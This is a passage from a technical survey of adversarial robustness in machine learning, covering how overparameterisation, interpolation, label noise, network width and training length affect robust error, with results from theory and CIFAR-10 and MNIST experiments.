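| 2 | 0.766 | 0.746 | 1 |
| 8 | 1.090 | 0.999 | 1 |

At $d/n=8$, the interpolator does worse than predicting zero, and the best ridge solution keeps only about 1% of the true weight. Regularisation helps without noise, as the theorem shows, but here it does so by shrinking the weights almost to zero.

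Adversarial logistic regression can fit all perturbed training examples, and gradient descent then converges to the robust interpolator with the largest margin. With $d/n=8$, an $\ell_\infty$ radius of 0.1 and a true classifier that uses a single coordinate, a ridge penalty or early stopping lowered both clean and robust error. Donhauser and colleagues conjecture that maximising the smallest margin over nearly orthogonal examples spreads out the weights, giving them a large $\ell_1$ norm relative to their $\ell_2$ norm. Flipping some training labels improved the unregularised classifier because it made a complete fit impossible, but a well-chosen ridge penalty did better.

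These results concern only the interpolators that gradient descent finds. *On damage of interpolation to adversarial robustness in regression* (2026) points out that they leave open whether other interpolators are more robust.

### Choosing the penalty for the attack

The 2024 analysis by Vilucchio and colleagues gives exact errors for classifiers that combine adversarial training with any $\ell_r$ penalty. It splits the robust error into the clean error and the boundary error, the share of examples that the classifier gets right without an attack but wrong under one. Under an $\ell_\infty$ attack, the boundary error goes to zero as data become scarce only for the $\ell_1$ penalty, which is why $\ell_1$ outperforms $\ell_2$ when $n/d$ is small and the attack radius is large. At $n=d$, the best $r$ falls smoothly from 2 towards 1 as the radius grows, so neither standard penalty is best for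 attacks of intermediate radius.

They also prove uniform Rademacher bounds for attacks that can reach further in some directions than in others. Suppose that along direction $i$ the attacker can move an input by up to $\varepsilon/\sqrt{\lambda_i}$, and the weights satisfy $\sum_i\alpha_iw_i^2\le W^2$. The attack then adds at most

$$\frac{\varepsilon W}{2\sqrt n}\max_i\frac1{\sqrt{\lambda_i\alpha_i}}$$

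to the complexity. If the attacker can reach ten times as far in one direction as in the others, penalising squared weights there 100 times as heavily cuts this term by a factor of ten. In the exact calculations this matched penalty also gave the lowest robust error, with an advantage that grew with the radius. The bound gets the choice of penalty right here even though it isn't tight.

### More features can help against one attack and hurt against another

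Ribeiro and Schön (2022), in *Overparameterized Linear Regression under Adversarial Attacks*, studied the minimum-norm interpolator without adversarial training. They show that, for any data distribution, the robust squared error is between one and two times $M^2+\varepsilon^2\|w\|_{p^*}^2$, where $M^2$ is the standard squared error, $w$ is the coefficient vector and $p^*$ is the exponent dual to that of the attack's $\ell_p$ norm. The effect of extra features then depends on whether they raise or lower $\|w\|_{p^*}$.

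For independent features of fixed size, the squared $\ell_2$ norm falls roughly like $n/P$ beyond $P=n$. Their example has true weights of squared length 2 and noise variance 1. Combining the known limits for the clean error and the norm with the Gaussian formula above gives, for an $\ell_2$ attack with $\varepsilon=2$:

| $P/n$ | Clean error | Squared weight norm | Robust error |
|---|---|---|---|
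| 0.1 | 1.1 | 2.1 | 14.4 |
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 3.0 | 21.8 |
| 2 | 3.0 | 2.0 | 18.8 |
| 10 | 2.9 | 0.31 | 7.2 |
| Infinite | 3.0 | 0 | 3.0 |

Overparameterisation helps a great deal against this attack, but again because the predictor approaches zero, whose error is also 3.

The improvement is more useful in a second model, whose features are noisy measurements of a few hidden variables that determine the label. Each new feature helps average out the noise. The simplest case has one hidden variable $y$ of variance 1, and each of $P$ features equals $y/\sqrt P$ plus noise of variance $1/P$. Giving every feature the weight $1/\sqrt P$ predicts $y$ with error $1/P$. These weights have $\ell_2$ norm 1 but $\ell_1$ norm $\sqrt P$. At $\varepsilon=0.1$, going from 100 to 10,000 features lowers the robust error under an $\ell_2$ attack from 0.036 to 0.012, but raises it under an $\ell_\infty$ attack from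 1.2 to 100.

The second comparison depends on how the features scale, as it did for the resized MNIST images. If the input's $\ell_2$ length is fixed, a typical feature has size 0.14 with 100 features, which is slightly more than the attack radius, but only 0.014 with 10,000. If the radius shrinks in proportion, to 0.01, the $\ell_\infty$ robust error with 10,000 features is about 1.0 instead of 100.

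Ribeiro and Schön find the same pattern for interpolators trained on 200 examples with 20 hidden variables. The error under $\ell_\infty$ attacks grows linearly with $P$ when they hold the $\ell_2$ length of the input fixed, but stays roughly constant when they hold the size of the largest feature fixed. The error under $\ell_2$ attacks falls as $P$ grows under either scaling. The explanation relies partly on a conjecture about the $\ell_1$ norm of random projections, which their simulations support.

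The lasso, which penalises the $\ell_1$ norm of the weights, and $\ell_\infty$ adversarial training both stop that norm from growing as parameters are added, while ridge regression does not. But if the input's $\ell_2$ length is fixed, the lasso and adversarial training eventually shrink the weights to zero, so they avoid very large errors without predicting accurately.

### What decides the sign

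These results disagree about overparameterisation mainly because they hold different things fixed:

| Result | Training | Held fixed as $P$ grows | Robust error as $P$ grows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ribeiro and Schön, $\ell_2$ attack | Minimum-norm fit | $n$, radius, size of each feature | Falls well beyond $P=n$ |
| Ribeiro and Schön, $\ell_\infty$ attack | Minimum-norm fit | $n$, radius, $\ell_2$ length of the input | Grows without limit |
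| Ribeiro and Schön, $\ell_\infty$ attack | Minimum-norm fit | $n$, radius, size of the largest feature | Roughly constant |
| Donhauser and colleagues, $\ell_2$ attack, no noise | Minimum-norm fit | Radius, size of each feature, length of the true weights | Rises above the zero predictor's error, then returns to it |
| Hassani and Javanmard, weak $\ell_2$ attack | Adversarial, no added penalty | $n/d$, radius, input distribution | Lowest at a finite $P/n$, then rises |

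In the classification analyses with $\ell_\infty$ attacks, the attack radius shrinks like $1/\sqrt d$, because otherwise the attack would overwhelm the margin of any classifier with evenly spread weights as $d$ grows.

The effect of adding parameters also depends on which error is measured. *On the Existence of Consistent Adversarial Attacks in High-Dimensional Linear Classification* (Vilucchio, Zdeborová and Loureiro, 2025) derives exact errors for adversarially trained classifiers whose features are transformations of hidden variables, and compares the usual robust error with errors that count only consistent attacks. More parameters can improve overall robustness while making the classifier more vulnerable on some inputs. Trends over a moderate range of $P$ can also reverse in the extreme limit.

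### Networks that learn their features

Very wide networks whose weights barely move during training behave like linear models in fixed features, so this theory fits them most closely. Some of its conclusions are more likely than others to hold for networks that learn their features.

The tradeoff between clean error and slope should carry over, at least for small attacks, because a small perturbation changes any smooth function by about $\varepsilon$ times the dual norm of its gradient. For larger attacks, Ribeiro and Schön have only an upper bound based on the Lipschitz constant. Donhauser and colleagues found some direct support for stopping before interpolation. Early stopping improved the robust accuracy of their shallow networks on a cleaned set of handwritten ones and threes, where label noise is very unlikely to explain the improvement.

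The $\ell_\infty$ error grows with $P$ because increasing $P$ adds input coordinates for the attacker to change. Widening a network leaves the number of pixels the same, so this growth doesn't apply to width. It is more relevant to changes in image resolution.

The rise in the random-feature curves is the hardest result to extend beyond this model. In regression, even the true function has a positive robust training loss, since its output changes within the attack radius, and a wide enough network can lower that loss by memorising. In classification with well-separated classes, the true classifier can fit every perturbed example, so a network doesn't need to memorise to fit them. The random-feature problem is also convex, so gradient descent finds the memorising solution. A network with all its layers trained can fit the same data in many ways, and the formulas don't determine which one training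 will find.

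## When fitting noisy data under attack is benign and when it is harmful

A network can fit every training label, including wrong ones, and still be almost as accurate on new inputs as the noise allows, which is called benign overfitting. A one-dimensional example shows how the same network can fail under attack.

Suppose inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the true label is always $+1$, and 10 of 100 training examples carry the wrong label $-1$. A classifier outputs $+1$ everywhere except in a narrow spike around each mislabelled point, reaching 0.0001 to either side. It fits all 100 labels, and its clean error is only 0.2% because the spikes cover only 0.2% of the interval. An attacker who can move an input by up to 0.01 can reach a spike from any input within 0.0101 of the spike's centre. If the mislabelled points are well separated, this gives a robust error of 20.2%. Making the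 spikes narrower would bring the clean error close to zero but leave the robust error at about 20%.

Adversarial training needs wider spikes, because robust interpolation requires the wrong label at every allowed perturbation of a mislabelled point. Each spike must extend at least 0.01 to either side of its point. The spikes then cover 20% of the interval, and the attacker can reach them from 40% of it. In high dimensions both fractions can be tiny, because a ball of radius $\varepsilon$ fills very little of the space and a new input is usually far from every training point.

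### Very wide networks

In very wide networks, which behave almost like linear models, the features are the derivatives of the output with respect to the weights at the random starting point. The neural tangent kernel $K(x,x')$ is the inner product of these features at two inputs, and at infinite width it stays fixed throughout training. Let $X$ be the training inputs and $y$ their labels. For the squared loss and an initial output of zero, continuous gradient descent for time $t$ gives

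$$f_t(x)=K(x,X)\,K(X,X)^{-1}\bigl(I-e^{-tK(X,X)/n}\bigr)y.$$

Training first fits the label patterns with large kernel eigenvalues. As $t$ grows, the exponential goes to zero and the network fits every label exactly, with the smallest norm the kernel allows.

*Convergence of Adversarial Training in Overparametrized Neural Networks* (Gao, Cai and colleagues, 2019) proves that adversarial training converges in this regime. The algorithm keeps each layer's weights within $R/\sqrt m$ of their starting values. After about $R^2L^2/\tau^2$ steps, at least one network reached during training has a training loss, under the attack used in training, within $\tau$ of the best robust loss in that region. The usual convergence proofs fail because the perturbed input may change abruptly when the weights change. This proof instead allows the loss to change arbitrarily at every step, and relies on the output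 being nearly linear in the weights at whatever input the attack supplies.

The required width is of order $R^9L^{16}/\tau^7$. For $L=3$, $R=1$ and $\tau=0.1$, that is about $4\times10^{14}$ units per layer, ignoring constants. The proof that the region contains a robust fit also needs a width exponential in $d$. *Over-parameterized Adversarial Training* (Zhang, Plevrakis and colleagues, 2020) reduced the width and running time to polynomial for ReLU networks, by showing that networks near their starting point can approximate a step function. Both results concern the training loss and give no guarantee for new inputs.

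Fu and Wang (2023), in *Theoretical Analysis of Robust Overfitting for Wide DNNs*, studied what happens when adversarial training continues for a long time. They replace the fixed radius with an attacker who follows the gradient of the loss for a set time at a set speed. Let $r_t=f_t(X)-y$ be the clean errors on the training set. For the squared loss, the attack multiplies them by some matrix $A_t$. In the linearised network, absorbing constants into the time scale, training then follows

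$$\frac{dr_t}{dt}=-K(X,X)A_tr_t,\qquad \frac{df_t(x)}{dt}=-K(x,X)A_tr_t=K(x,X)K(X,X)^{-1}\frac{dr_t}{dt}.$$

Integrating the second equation removes $A_t$. If the training errors go to zero, the final prediction at $x$ is $f_0(x)-K(x,X)K(X,X)^{-1}r_0$, the same as without an attack. The attack changes the path of training but not the final predictor, so any robustness gained early in training is lost. Fu and Wang propose this as the main cause of robust overfitting.

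The result depends on the model of the attacker. Once the network fits a clean example exactly, the gradient of the squared loss there is zero, so the modelled attacker can't perturb the example. An attacker with a fixed radius could still change the output. In linear regression with a fixed radius, adversarial training likewise ends at the minimum-norm interpolator only for small radii, so the explanation is most plausible for weak attacks. The linearised analysis also computes the direction of the attack from the untrained network.

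Very wide networks can be robust without any adversarial training if training stops early. Hou, Peng and Yang (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness of NTK Neural Networks*, studied regression in a fixed dimension with noisy labels and a true function of smoothness $a$, roughly the number of derivatives it has. They measure the worst squared difference between the prediction at the attacked input and the true value at the original one. Under an $\ell_2$ attack, the best error that any method can guarantee is of order

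$$\varepsilon^{2\min(1,a)}+n^{-2a/(2a+d)}.$$

The first term is the error due to the attack, and the second is the ordinary error from learning with $n$ examples. For $a>d/2$, standard training reaches this rate if it stops at about $t=n^{(d+1)/(2a+d)}$.

Once $t$ exceeds $n^{1+6/d}$, the robust error is at least a constant times $\log(n\varepsilon^d)$, if $n\varepsilon^d$ grows without limit. Up to a constant, $n\varepsilon^d$ is the number of training inputs within the attacker's reach of a new input. A network that fits the labels exactly also fits their noise, so the attacker can move the new input to the training input within reach that has the largest noise. Among $k$ Gaussian noise values with standard deviation $s$, the largest is about $s\sqrt{2\log k}$, so the squared error grows like $\log k$. This reasoning applies to any exact interpolator. Hou and colleagues prove the same lower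 bound for a kernel with a narrow spike added, whose interpolator's clean error tends to zero.

The lower bound matters only when training points are dense. With $d=5$ and $\varepsilon=0.1$, $n\varepsilon^d$ reaches 1 only at 100,000 examples, and for images $n\varepsilon^d$ is practically zero. In experiments with exact kernel dynamics, robust error fell and then rose on one-dimensional data, five-dimensional data and a medical dataset with ten variables. On the last two, it levelled off instead of growing sharply.

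### Two-layer networks that learn features

Wang, Zhang and Arora (2024), in *Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training of Neural Networks*, object that the convergence results depend on there being a robust network near the starting point, and cite a proof that networks there are vulnerable. Fu and Wang reply that this proof is unrealistic because it requires inputs on the unit sphere. Wang, Zhang and Arora prove their own theorem for two-layer networks whose weights can move arbitrarily far. They build on *Benign Overfitting in Adversarially Robust Linear Classification* (Chen, Cao and Gu, 2021), which proved near-optimal clean and robust error for adversarially trained linear classifiers under moderate attacks. But they call that earlier claim questionable because the paper doesn't prove that the trained classifier has a small robust training error.

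As in the Gaussian model of Schmidt and colleagues, an input is a signal vector times the true label plus noise, $x=y\mu+\xi$. Here the noise $\xi$ has independent coordinates of roughly unit size. At most a share $\beta$ of the labels are then flipped. Training minimises the logistic loss under exact $\ell_2$ attacks, starting from very small weights, and adjusts only the first layer. The main conditions, for a large constant $C$, are:

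- **Dimension:** $d$ is at least $C$ times both $n\|\mu\|^2$ and $n^2(\log n+\varepsilon^2)$.
- **Signal:** $\|\mu\|^4$ is at least $Cd$ for smooth activations, or of order $d/n$ with logarithmic factors for ReLU.
- **Noise and radius:** $\beta$ is at most $1/C$, and $\varepsilon$ is at most $\|\mu\|$.

With high probability, the trained network then classifies every attacked training example as labelled, including the flipped ones. Its robust test error is at most

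$$\beta+2\exp\left(-c\Bigl(\frac{\|\mu\|^2}{C}\sqrt{\frac nd}-\varepsilon\Bigr)^2\right)$$

when the radius is below the first term in the bracket. Since the test labels are noisy too, an error of about $\beta$ is close to the best achievable.

Wang and colleagues show that training stays close to linear, so the linear classifier $w=\sum_iy_ix_i$ illustrates the mechanism. Take $n=100$, $d=1{,}000{,}000$, $\|\mu\|=50$ and 10 flipped labels. The signal part of $w$ is $80\mu$, with length 4,000, and the noise part has length about 10,000. A new input lies on the correct side of the decision boundary, at an average distance of 18.6 with a standard deviation of 1. A mislabelled training input lies about 74 from the boundary on the side of its wrong label, because $w$ includes that input's own noise vector. An attack of radius 10 therefore changes neither prediction. It also can't exploit the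 memorised labels by moving a new input close to a mislabelled training input, because the two are typically about 1,400 apart.

If the radius is at least $\|\mu\|$, the attacker can erase the signal, and every classifier has a robust error of at least 1/2. In experiments with 100 examples and 10% flipped labels, the robust training loss went to zero while the robust test error approached 10%, as the theorem implies. But the dimension condition excludes standard image datasets such as CIFAR-10, where $n^2$ is 2.5 billion and $d$ is 3,072.

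### Three regimes for vision transformers

A vision transformer cuts an image into patches and uses attention weights to set how much each patch contributes to the output. *Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training for Vision Transformers* (Zhang, Ding and colleagues, 2026) analyses a simplified version with one attention layer followed by a fixed linear layer. One patch contains a class-specific signal vector of length $\|\mu\|$, and the others contain Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ per coordinate. The attacker can move every patch by up to $\varepsilon$ in $\ell_2$ norm.

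Let $d$ be the dimension of a patch, $d_h$ the hidden dimension of the attention layer and $\tau$ the target training loss. The signal-to-noise ratio is $S=\|\mu\|/(\sigma\sqrt d)$. The theorem requires $d$ to be at least of order $n^2d_h/\tau^2$, and $d_h$ to be at least of order $n^2/\tau^2$ times the larger of $S^4$ and $S^{-4}$, up to logarithms. The outcome then depends on the radius:

- Up to about $\|\mu\|/\log d_h$, attention learns to favour the signal patch, much as it does without an attack. This requires $nS^2$ to be at least a constant.
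- From there up to a constant fraction of $\|\mu\|$, the perturbations cancel the attention updates. All patches keep nearly equal weights, and the transformer behaves like a linear model. It can still become robust, but it needs $nS^2$ of order $1/\tau$, and training takes longer by a factor equal to the number of patches.
- At $\|\mu\|$ and above, every classifier has a robust error of at least 1/4.

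In the first two regimes the robust test error is at most

$$\exp\bigl(-C\,dS^2(1-\varepsilon/\|\mu\|)^2\bigr).$$

The limit on the radius is lower than this formula gives. The two signal vectors are orthogonal, so their midpoint is only $0.71\|\mu\|$ from each. An attacker with that radius can move either class's signal patch to the midpoint, which makes the classes indistinguishable and forces a robust error of at least 1/2.

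The data model also contains no wrong labels, so "benign overfitting" here means reaching a very low training loss with a network large enough to memorise noise patches. This is a weaker result than fitting flipped labels harmlessly. On synthetic data with up to 22 training examples, high robust accuracy appeared roughly where $nS^2$ exceeded a constant. These experiments used $d=1{,}024$ and $d_h=128$, so $n^2d_h$ reaches about 62,000 at $n=22$, and they support the trend outside the range that the theorem covers.

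### Memorisation under a stronger attack

Similar data can lead to the opposite outcome when the attack removes almost all of the signal. Li and Li (2023), in *On the Clean Generalization and Robust Overfitting in Adversarial Training*, also use inputs with one signal patch and several noise patches, and again no flipped labels. Their two-layer convolutional network has a width of order $n$. The radius is

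$$\varepsilon=\|\mu\|\left(1-\frac{1}{\sqrt d\,\operatorname{polylog}(d)}\right),$$

where $d$ is the dimension of a patch and polylog stands for a power of $\log d$. During training, the attacker may change only the signal patch, and only along the signal direction.

Training has three stages. The network first learns the signal well enough to classify clean inputs. The attack leaves only a tiny part of the signal, so the gradient that further strengthens the signal weights becomes very small. The network then reduces its robust training loss by memorising each training example's noise patches, which this attacker can't change. After training, the clean test error and the robust training error are both close to zero, but the robust test error is at least about 1/2 because new inputs have different noise patches.

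This failure comes from training, at least against the attack used during training. A classifier that used only the signal would withstand that attack on every input, since the attack radius is slightly smaller than the signal length. The synthetic experiment, however, used a signal of length 10 and a radius of 10, so the attacker could erase the signal and no classifier could exceed 50% robust accuracy. The reported test accuracies of 98.5% clean and 17.5% robust therefore don't show how much of the failure was due to memorisation.

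Wang and colleagues' theorem covers attack radii well below the signal length, whereas Li and Li's radius approaches the full signal length as $d$ grows. Neither result determines what happens at a radius of, say, 90% of the signal length. Wang and colleagues list moderate-strength attacks as an open problem.

### Small clean error with large weights

Weak attacks can also be harmful if memorising noise requires large weights. Hao and Zhang (2024), in *The Surprising Harmfulness of Benign Overfitting for Adversarial Robustness*, study minimum-norm linear regression without adversarial training. They assume that a few directions of the data have large variance and very many have small variance. The clean error of an interpolator is known to vanish under these conditions.

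For example, suppose the label is one strong feature of variance 1 plus noise of variance 1, and the input also contains a million weak features whose variances add up to 1. With 1,000 training examples, the weak parts of the inputs are nearly orthogonal vectors of length about 1. The minimum-norm fit absorbs the noise in each label by adding a multiple of that example's weak part to the weights. Together, these additions have a squared length of about 1,000, but they raise the clean error by only 0.001 because each weak feature has a variance of one millionth.

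An $\ell_2$ attack of radius 0.1 raises the squared error by at least $0.1^2\times1{,}000=10$. The attack moves the input mostly in a direction where the data have a standard deviation of only 0.001, so the perturbation is about 100 times that size. More generally, if the weak features have total variance $T$ and the label noise has variance $s^2$, the squared weight norm is at least of order $ns^2/T$. Hao and Zhang prove that, for any fixed radius, the robust error grows without limit if $s^2$ is much larger than $T/n$.

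The result differs from the earlier classification example because of how the radius compares with the size of a typical prediction divided by the weight norm. In that example, this ratio was 18.6, which is larger than the radius of 10. Here the ratio is about 0.03, which is smaller than the radius of 0.1.

Without label noise, the minimum-norm fit is a projection of the true weights, so its norm can't exceed theirs. The harm that Donhauser and colleagues found in noiseless interpolation stays bounded.

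A ridge penalty would fix the problem in this example. Adding 31 to the diagonal of the matrix of inner products between training inputs reduces the squared norm of the noise weights from 1,000 to about 1 and leaves the clean error nearly unchanged. This works because all the signal is in one strong direction. Hao and Zhang prove that no ridge penalty works this well when the variances and the true coefficients decay slowly and the label noise is not too large. Either the robust error diverges, or the ratio of the clean error to that of the unpenalised fit grows without limit. In the second case the clean error can still go to zero, only more slowly, so the theorem doesn't rule out a penalty that eventually makes both errors small.

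They extend the divergence result to two-layer networks in the kernel regime, with $d$ much larger than $n$ and width much larger than $d^2$. Hou and colleagues object that the assumptions effectively reduce the kernel to a linear model.

### Good robust interpolators exist

In *Can overfitted deep neural networks in adversarial training generalize?*, Shi, Liu and colleagues (2024) ask whether a network can fit noisy training data robustly and still have a low robust test error. They construct one that approximates the best possible classifier, except in a small region around each training point, where its output matches the training label. When the data density is bounded relative to the uniform distribution, these regions add at most order $(2\varepsilon)^dn$ to the clean error and $(4\varepsilon)^dn$ to the robust error under an $\ell_\infty$ attack. The robust error rate matches a lower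 bound for all robust interpolators of that size. For $d=1$ the two rates differ by a factor of two, as do the 20% and 40% in the one-dimensional example.

The construction requires separated classes and a radius below one sixth of the smallest distance between two training inputs. The probability of the label $+1$ must also stay at least $\zeta$ away from 1/2 and have $a$ derivatives. The number of parameters is then of order

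$$n+\zeta^{-d/a}\log(1/\zeta).$$

Shi and colleagues conclude that slightly more parameters than examples are enough if the target is smooth. At image dimensions, however, the target must be extremely smooth. With $\zeta=0.1$, $d=3{,}072$ and $n=50{,}000$, the second term falls to about $n$ only if the smoothness $a$ is at least about 650.

The construction also uses the data distribution, which a learner doesn't know. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that they prove only that such networks exist and leave open whether an optimisation algorithm can find them. Li and Li use almost the same construction to build a bad interpolator. They start with a classifier that is accurate on clean inputs but not robust, then add regions around the training points, which takes about $nd$ more parameters. A sufficiently large network can therefore represent both kinds of robust interpolator, and parameter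 counts alone can't determine which one training will produce.

### Why the theorems are compatible

The theorems that guarantee low robust error after overfitting all limit the attack radius relative to the signal or to the distance between training points. In the results where overfitting is harmful, either the attack radius exceeds one of these limits or memorised noise can make the weights very large.

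| Result | Training | Data | Attack radius | Robust error on new inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hou and colleagues, early stopping | Standard, very wide network | Fixed $d$, noisy labels, smooth target | Any radius up to 1 | Best possible rate |
| Hou and colleagues, long training | Standard, very wide network | Fixed $d$, Gaussian label noise | Reaches more and more training points as $n$ grows | Grows without limit |
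| Fu and Wang | Adversarial, infinite width, squared loss | Any fixed training set | Replaced by a search speed | Returns to that of standard training |
| Hao and Zhang | Standard, minimum-norm fit | Noisy labels, many weak directions | Any fixed positive radius | Grows without limit |
| Wang and colleagues | Adversarial, two-layer network | $d$ far above $n^2$, few flipped labels, strong signal | Well below the signal length | Close to the label-noise rate |
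| Zhang, Ding and colleagues | Adversarial, simplified transformer | $d$ far above $n^2$, no flipped labels, sufficient signal | Up to a constant fraction of the signal length | Close to zero |
| Li and Li | Adversarial, two-layer convolutional network | No flipped labels, signal stronger than noise | Almost the full signal length | At least about 1/2 |
| Shi and colleagues | None, the network is constructed | Separated classes, smooth label probabilities | Below one sixth of the smallest distance between training inputs | Close to the best achievable |

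## What experiments show about width and robust error

Widening a network can move its robust training error, its robust test error and the gap between them in different directions. When Mądry and colleagues enlarged their MNIST networks, robust accuracy rose sharply but the gap stayed small, because nearly all of the improvement came from fitting the training data better. On CIFAR-10, large networks can fit almost every attacked training image, so the gap accounts for most of their robust test error.

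### Enough capacity to fit attacked images

A robust classifier must correctly label a whole region around each training image, which requires a more complicated decision boundary than fitting the images alone. Mądry and colleagues tested this by making the layers of their CIFAR-10 network ten times wider. Some small networks collapsed to predicting a single class, and the others lost accuracy on clean images. Widening also made networks trained only on clean images more resistant to single-step attacks, though this is a much weaker kind of robustness.

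These experiments mostly show what happens when a network has too little capacity to fit the attacked data, so it is still unclear how further widening affects robust error once the network can fit that data.

### Robust overfitting

Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, trained large networks until they converged and tracked robust test error along the way. On CIFAR-10 it dropped to 43.2% shortly after training first lowered its step size, then climbed to 51.4% while robust training error kept falling. The same thing happened on every dataset they tried:

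| Dataset and attack | Lowest robust test error | Robust test error at the end |
|---|---|---|
| SVHN, $\ell_\infty$, 8/255 | 39.0% | 45.6% |
| CIFAR-10, $\ell_\infty$, 8/255 | 43.2% | 51.4% |
| CIFAR-10, $\ell_2$, 128/255 | 28.4% | 31.1% |
| CIFAR-100, $\ell_\infty$, 8/255 | 71.9% | 78.6% |
| ImageNet, $\ell_\infty$, 4/255 | 62.7% | 85.5% |

(The final ImageNet figure is noisy, with a standard deviation of almost 9 points over the last five passes through the data.) On CIFAR-10, clean test error fell slightly over the same period, from 13.9% to 13.4%, so clean accuracy alone gave no reason to stop training.

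Stopping training early prevents most of the rise in robust error. It brought plain adversarial training to 43.2%, about the same as the 43.4% reported for TRADES, a later method that penalises changes in the network's predictions under attack. When Rice and colleagues ran TRADES to the end, its error rose to 50.6%. Much of the apparent progress in training algorithms had therefore come from stopping at a good time. The stopping points were chosen using the test set, but this introduced little bias. With a ResNet-18, choosing the stopping point on 1,000 held-out training images gave 46.9%, against 46.7% for the best checkpoint. Weight decay and two kinds of data augmentation all did worse than early stopping when training ran to the end.

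Rice and colleagues then varied the width of a wide ResNet and kept the training procedure the same. The error at the end of training first rose with width and then fell, the same double descent seen in clean training. The lowest error during training kept falling as the networks grew wider. But at every width, training to the end gave clearly higher error than stopping early.

More width and more training both let a network fit its data more closely, but in these experiments they had opposite effects on robust test error. This is hard to explain by the size of the function class alone, since early and late checkpoints of the same network belong to the same class.

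### Width and the stability of predictions

The sweep by Rice and colleagues varies width but keeps the regularisation fixed, and the best regularisation strength may depend on width. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2020) varied both in *Do Wider Neural Networks Really Help Adversarial Robustness?* They trained 34-layer wide ResNets on CIFAR-10 with TRADES, at 1, 5 and 10 times the basic width, and tried six values of $\lambda$, the weight on the TRADES penalty.

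A prediction is stable if the attack doesn't change it, whether or not it is correct. An image counts towards robust accuracy exactly when its prediction is correct and stable. In the table, the first three rows use the standard $\lambda=6$ and the last three use the best $\lambda$ for each width. The last column is the difference between the two columns before it.

| Width factor | $\lambda$ | Clean accuracy | Stable | Stable and correct (robust) | Stable but wrong |
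|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 76.3% | 69.3% | 47.8% | 21.5% |
| 5 | 6 | 84.4% | 68.3% | 54.5% | 13.8% |
| 10 | 6 | 84.9% | 67.3% | 54.2% | 13.1% |
| 1 | 9 | 73.8% | 71.9% | 48.0% | 23.9% |
| 5 | 12 | 81.6% | 72.0% | 55.6% | 16.4% |
| 10 | 18 | 82.2% | 72.0% | 56.4% | 15.6% |

Increasing the width from 5 to 10 gains nothing at $\lambda=6$ and about 0.8 points with $\lambda$ retuned, much less than the 7.6 points gained from width 1 to width 5. Anyone who tunes $\lambda$ on a small network and reuses it on a large one, as was common practice, will underestimate the large network.

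Wu, Chen and colleagues conclude from the falling stability that wider networks are more vulnerable to perturbations. I don't think the TRADES figures support this. Stability also counts wrong predictions that the attack leaves unchanged, so it can fall simply because the network makes fewer of them. A classifier that gives every image the same label, for example, is perfectly stable. Between widths 1 and 10 at $\lambda=6$, stability drops by 2 points, but the share of stable wrong predictions drops by more than 8. Among correctly classified images, the share that withstand the attack barely changes, from 62.7% to 63.8%. The results for plain adversarial training are better evidence for their conclusion, because there the same share falls from 62.1% to 58.5%.

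They also offer a theoretical explanation, showing that in very wide networks that stay close to their starting weights, the gradient of the loss with respect to the input is at most of order $\sqrt{mL}$. This upper bound allows the gradient to grow with width but doesn't prove that it does. Their measurements during TRADES training give more direct evidence, as the largest input gradient along the attack path was generally bigger in wider networks.

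By contrast, Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2022) prove in *Robustness in deep learning* that width hurts robustness in underparameterised networks and helps in overparameterised ones. However, their measure averages over perturbations instead of taking the worst one, and a change in width that improves average robustness may not improve worst-case robustness.

The effect of depth in their theory depends on the size of the random starting weights. When the weights barely move in training, depth improves robustness with LeCun initialisation and reduces it with He initialisation, which uses larger weights. Part of this difference may just be scale. In a ReLU network, LeCun initialisation halves the mean squared signal at each layer, so after ten layers the signal is about 1/32 of its original size. The output's response to perturbations shrinks too, but so do the margins, so the network is no harder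 to attack.

### How a weak attack makes a network look robust

All these comparisons assume that the attack works equally well on narrow and wide networks, but it may not. Suppose the correct class scores 11 higher than its only rival, and some allowed perturbation would reverse the order. Multiplying the last layer by ten raises the lead to 110 but changes no predictions, so the true robust error stays the same. But the gradient of the cross-entropy loss becomes proportional to $e^{-110}$, about $10^{-48}$, which single-precision arithmetic rounds to zero. The attack then has no direction to follow, so measured robust accuracy goes up.

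An attack on the difference between the two scores, such as the Carlini–Wagner attack, still succeeds because the gradient of that difference only becomes ten times larger. AutoAttack, the standard test suite, combines three gradient-based attacks, whose losses are less prone to this problem, with a random search that uses no gradients.

Width can cause the same failure. In *Towards Understanding Adversarial Examples Systematically* (2019), wider networks had smaller gradients and looked more robust to gradient-based attacks, but showed no real improvement under the Carlini–Wagner attack. The training method can matter even more. In *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025), a wide ResNet trained on single gradient-sign steps had no robustness to a stronger attack, like the network Mądry and colleagues trained the same way. A better single-step method reached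 51.3% accuracy under a 50-step attack but only 42.4% under AutoAttack. This gap of about 9 points is larger than the entire effect of width in the table above.

Rice and colleagues distinguish this collapse, called catastrophic overfitting, from robust overfitting. A stronger attack on the training images reveals catastrophic overfitting, but robust overfitting doesn't show up on those images because the network resists the attack there.

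Gupta, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Over-parameterization and Adversarial Robustness in Neural Networks*, suspected that earlier studies of width disagreed because some attacks had failed. They built a fully connected network and a convolutional network for MNIST, and a ResNet for CIFAR-10, each in ten widths at fixed depth. They attacked each network over a range of $\ell_2$ radii, checked the runs for six known signs of attack failure and found none, and repeated the tests with AutoAttack. In all three families, the wider networks had lower error under attack, even at widths where clean accuracy was barely improving.

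This experiment isolates the effect of width, but only for networks trained without attacks. Such networks usually have almost no robust accuracy at the standard radii, so the experiment shows that accuracy collapses more slowly in wide networks, not that width makes them robust. Each figure is based on 1,000 test images, which gives a standard error of up to 1.6 percentage points. The result agrees with the experiments of von Berg and colleagues, in which the distance to the decision boundary grew with width.

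Wu, Chen and colleagues also tested their best networks with AutoAttack. Their width-10 network had a robust accuracy of 54.7%, compared with 56.5% under a 20-step attack. A 28-layer network of the same width, trained with extra unlabelled images, reached 60.0%, and doubling its width raised this to 61.8%. The extra data appear to have improved robust accuracy more than the extra width did here, although the networks trained with and without those data also differed in depth.

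### The best results so far

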